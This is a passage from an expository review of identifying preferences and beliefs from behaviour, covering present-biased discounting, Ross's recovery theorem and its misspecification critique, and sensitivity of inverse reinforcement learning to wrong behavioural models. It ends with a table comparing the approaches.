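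The comment doesn't show that the three factors are impossible to recover. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov say their later results confirm that Chan's related model of welfare benefit choices is identified, and that Fang and Wang's may be too. In a particular application, a researcher can check whether the factors can be recovered by solving the equations and counting the solutions. For people who foresee their own present bias, two restrictions that apply two and three periods before a known end leave at most six pairs of factors, except in degenerate cases.

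### Investors' beliefs and asset prices

Asset prices also reflect both what people want and what they expect. *The Recovery Theorem* (Ross, 2011) reports that when prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, are read as probabilities, they imply a higher chance of a 25% fall within a month than past returns do. Either investors think a crash is more likely than past returns suggest, or they will pay a lot to insure against one.

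Imagine a security that pays $1 next year if the economy is in state s′ and nothing otherwise. Its price today, in state s, is

a(s′|s) = b(s′|s) · m(s,s′),

where b is the probability investors give to s′ and m is what a dollar in s′ is worth to them now. Prices reveal only the product. With S states there are S² prices, but there are S² unknown values of m and another S(S − 1) unknown probabilities.

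Ross's solution is to restrict preferences. He assumes that the market behaves like a single investor for whom an extra dollar has a value u(s) that depends only on the current state, so that m(s,s′) = βu(s′)/u(s). Only the ratios of the u's matter, so preferences now have S unknowns, including β. Together with the probabilities that makes S², the same as the number of prices. Since the probabilities from each state sum to one,

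Σₛ′ a(s′|s)/u(s′) = β/u(s).

The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices with positive entries, guarantees that, apart from the choice of unit, these equations have only one solution in which a dollar has a positive value in every state.

Suppose there are two states, boom and slump, and each has a security that pays a dollar if that state comes next. In a boom, the boom security costs 86.4 cents and the slump security costs 12 cents. In a slump, they cost 38.4 and 48 cents. The only positive solution has a discount factor of 0.96 and makes a dollar worth 25% more in a slump than in a boom. Investors in a boom must therefore give a slump a probability of 0.12/(0.96 × 1.25), or 10%, though the method doesn't assume that they are right.

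*Misspecified Recovery* (Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman, 2014) examines what the method recovers when its assumption about preferences is false. One important case is a shock with permanent effects. If each slump permanently lowers living standards, a second slump makes an extra dollar even more valuable than the first did. Ross's formula can't represent this, because the ratio of u(slump) to itself is always 1.

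Suppose investors always give a slump next year a 10% chance. Whatever the present state, they value a dollar next year at 90 cents now if a boom comes and $1.80 if a slump comes. A security that pays a dollar in a boom then always costs 81 cents, and one that pays a dollar in a slump always costs 18 cents. Ross's equations have a positive solution for these prices, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a dollar worth the same in both states. The recovered chance of a slump is 0.18/0.99, or about 18%. It exceeds the investors' actual 10% because the method treats all of the extra value they place on money in a slump as a belief that slumps are more likely.

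Borovička and colleagues prove that, in general, each recovered probability equals the investors' own probability multiplied by a distortion that cannot be inferred from prices. *Positive Eigenfunctions of Markovian Pricing Operators* (2014) likewise describes Ross's assumption as the special case with no distortion. Hansen and Scheinkman had calculated the same probabilities in 2009, but they used them to study how markets price long-term risk and did not treat them as anyone's beliefs.

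Borovička and colleagues applied Ross's method to Bansal and Yaron's model of asset prices, with parameters chosen to match the behaviour of consumption. The recovered probabilities differed substantially from the model's true probabilities. They were close to the "risk-neutral" probabilities, which an analyst gets by assuming that a dollar next period is worth the same in every state. That is Savage's assumption, which Ross's method was supposed to avoid. Because this result comes from a model, it shows only that the distortion could be large in real markets.

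If Ross's assumption holds, investors must expect the longest-term bonds to grow at least as fast, on average, as any other investment, with growth measured as the logarithm of the return. But Ross notes that American shares have long outperformed fixed-income investments. Investors who know that history would probably not expect bonds to grow as fast as shares, which is a good reason to doubt the assumption. Asking investors what they expect would test it more directly.

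### How costly is a wrong assumption?

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred preferences. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies this for three standard models of the demonstrator. The demonstrator always chooses the best action in the first, receives an entropy bonus in the second, and in the third makes random errors now but plans as if there will be none later. For each model, the paper derives exact conditions on how far the demonstrator's policy can depart from the model before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

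Some errors are harmless. An analyst who sets the scale of the taste shocks to 1 when it is really 2 infers rewards that are half their true size, but the best policy stays the same. Skalse and Abate also analyse wrong discount factors and wrong transition probabilities, which can be more harmful.

Reward shaping adds βΣₛ′ p(s′|s,a)h(s′) − h(s) to the reward, where h can be any function of the state. This leaves behaviour unchanged only if the analyst has the right discount factor β and transition probabilities p. Suppose the analyst uses a discount factor of 0.90 when the true one is 0.91, and happens to pick a reward with h equal to 100 for high income and 0 for low income. The added terms no longer cancel across periods, so an agent that uses the true discount factor will behave as if its reward were 0.01 × 100 = 1 lower for every arrival in the high-income bracket. If h were −100 for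 high income, the agent would behave as if its reward were 1 higher. An error of one percentage point in a transition probability has an effect of almost the same size.

The damage grows with h, and observed behaviour does not limit how large h can be. This is a worst case, because an analyst with good grounds for fixing the reward of one action has also fixed h. In the household example, with the reward for staying at home fixed at zero, lowering the assumed discount factor from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the inferred reward for working in low-income households only from 0.62 to 0.75. The predicted share who would work if work stopped affecting income rises from 65% to 68%. Changing the reward for staying at home had a much larger effect, lowering the predicted share to 51%.

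Experiments also give mixed results. Chan and colleagues (2021), cited by Skalse and Abate, found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Freedman and colleagues (2020), also cited by Skalse and Abate, found that a mistake about which options a person had can be catastrophic. In simulations by An and colleagues, wrongly assuming that the agent's beliefs were correct badly distorted the inferred rewards. In the tennis study, a small change in the assumed goal greatly changed the inferred beliefs.

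The most useful way to test how much wrong assumptions matter would be to give people known goals in realistic tasks and check whether each method recovers those goals. Much of the testing so far has used simulated agents, whose errors the researchers chose.

### When more behaviour helps

More observations of the same kind reduce sampling error, which sometimes matters a great deal. Abbring and Daljord give an example with two exclusion restrictions. Discount factors of 0.17 and 0.90 satisfy the first, while 0.07 and 0.90 satisfy the second, so only 0.90 satisfies both. They then add sampling noise too small to change the choice probabilities at two decimal places. The solutions become 0.16 and 0.91 for the first restriction, and 0.25 and 0.68 for the second. No value satisfies both, and the data are compatible with anything from 0.10 to 0.28 or from 0.79 to 0.91. A larger sample would eventually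 leave only 0.90. But if the analyst has only the restriction that both 0.34 and 0.95 satisfy, a larger sample makes both estimates more precise without showing which is correct.

New variation, such as that from a known final period, can rule out explanations that more of the same data cannot. Abbring and Daljord prove that if rewards don't change over time, comparing the last two periods leaves at most one possible discount factor, outside degenerate cases. Comparing the last period with one k periods earlier leaves at most k. These results assume that the decision maker has correct expectations.

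Researchers have used choices made as a final period approaches to recover different unknowns. An and colleagues fix the discount factor and recover beliefs. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2021) assumes correct beliefs and recovers the discount factor, the present-bias factor and the rewards. Its method works only if people foresee their own present bias. If they misjudge it, their choices depend on how they expect to behave later, which the data don't record.

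The same behaviour can be explained by mistaken beliefs or by impatience. In the earlier example of women aged 58 to 60, a discount factor of 0.9 implied that they thought working raised their chance of a high income by 20 percentage points, and that already having a high income raised it by 40. A discount factor of 0.6, with beliefs of 30 and 60 points, fits every figure in that table equally well, because the discount factor always multiplies the beliefs. If the true effects are 30 and 60 points, an analyst who uses 0.9 will conclude that the women are patient but underestimate the effect of work, while one who uses 0.6 will conclude that they are well informed but impatient. Asking the women how much they think work improves their chances would help separate the two explanations, but adding more women of the same ages would not.

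In financial markets, prices for several dates can provide new variation. *Generalized Recovery* (2015) drops Ross's assumption that the transition probabilities stay the same over time, and finds that recovery is feasible when the number of future dates with observed prices exceeds the number of states. With S states, each extra date adds S equations, one for each price, but only S − 1 unknown probabilities, because the probabilities sum to one. The spare equation helps determine preferences. The method still requires preferences to have few enough unknowns, so it doesn't answer the objection about permanent shocks.

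Known payments seem the most trustworthy source of new variation. An experimenter can assign them at random, so differences in taste between the groups can't explain why one responds more. Responses to other sources are harder to interpret, because people approaching a final period are also getting older, and people in a new environment may take time to understand it.

The table compares the main approaches.

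| Approach | Main assumptions | What it recovers | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct expectations | People know the true probabilities; the analyst knows the discount factor and one action's reward | Rewards | Surveys that show mistaken beliefs, or wrong predictions after the environment changes |
| Exclusion restriction on rewards | Correct expectations; equal rewards in two known states | The discount factor, sometimes with several candidates, and rewards | No discount factor between 0 and 1 fits |
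| Known goals | The agent wants only the stated goal | Beliefs, given many goals or limits on the form of beliefs | Inferred beliefs that change with the stakes |
| Approach of a final period | Constant wants and beliefs; a known discount factor and some known beliefs | Rewards and beliefs | Extra periods that don't fit, or probabilities outside 0 to 1 |
| Asking people | People act on the beliefs they report | Beliefs and, combined with choices, rewards | Choices that stay the same when information changes the answers |
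| Learning both from demonstrations | Known goals on some tasks, or nearly optimal planning; similar planning on other tasks | Rewards and, in some methods, beliefs | Wrong inferences on tasks whose goals the analyst knows but held back |
| Comparing sequences | People add the rewards they see to the value of the final state | Rewards, but not beliefs about transitions | Preferences between sequences with the same ending that depend on what people expect next |
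| Asset prices | The value of a dollar depends only on the current state | Investors' beliefs and attitudes to risk | Investors who expect another asset to outgrow the longest-term bonds |

The approaches rest on different assumptions, so one can check another. An and colleagues inferred that low-income women at home believed they had a one-in-four chance of reaching the top income bracket within a year. Researchers could have asked such women directly in a survey. If the women had said 1%, either they had misreported their beliefs or the model's estimate reflected something other than optimism, such as a change in their taste for work. Telling some of them the true odds in an experiment could then help show which explanation was right, provided they believed the information.
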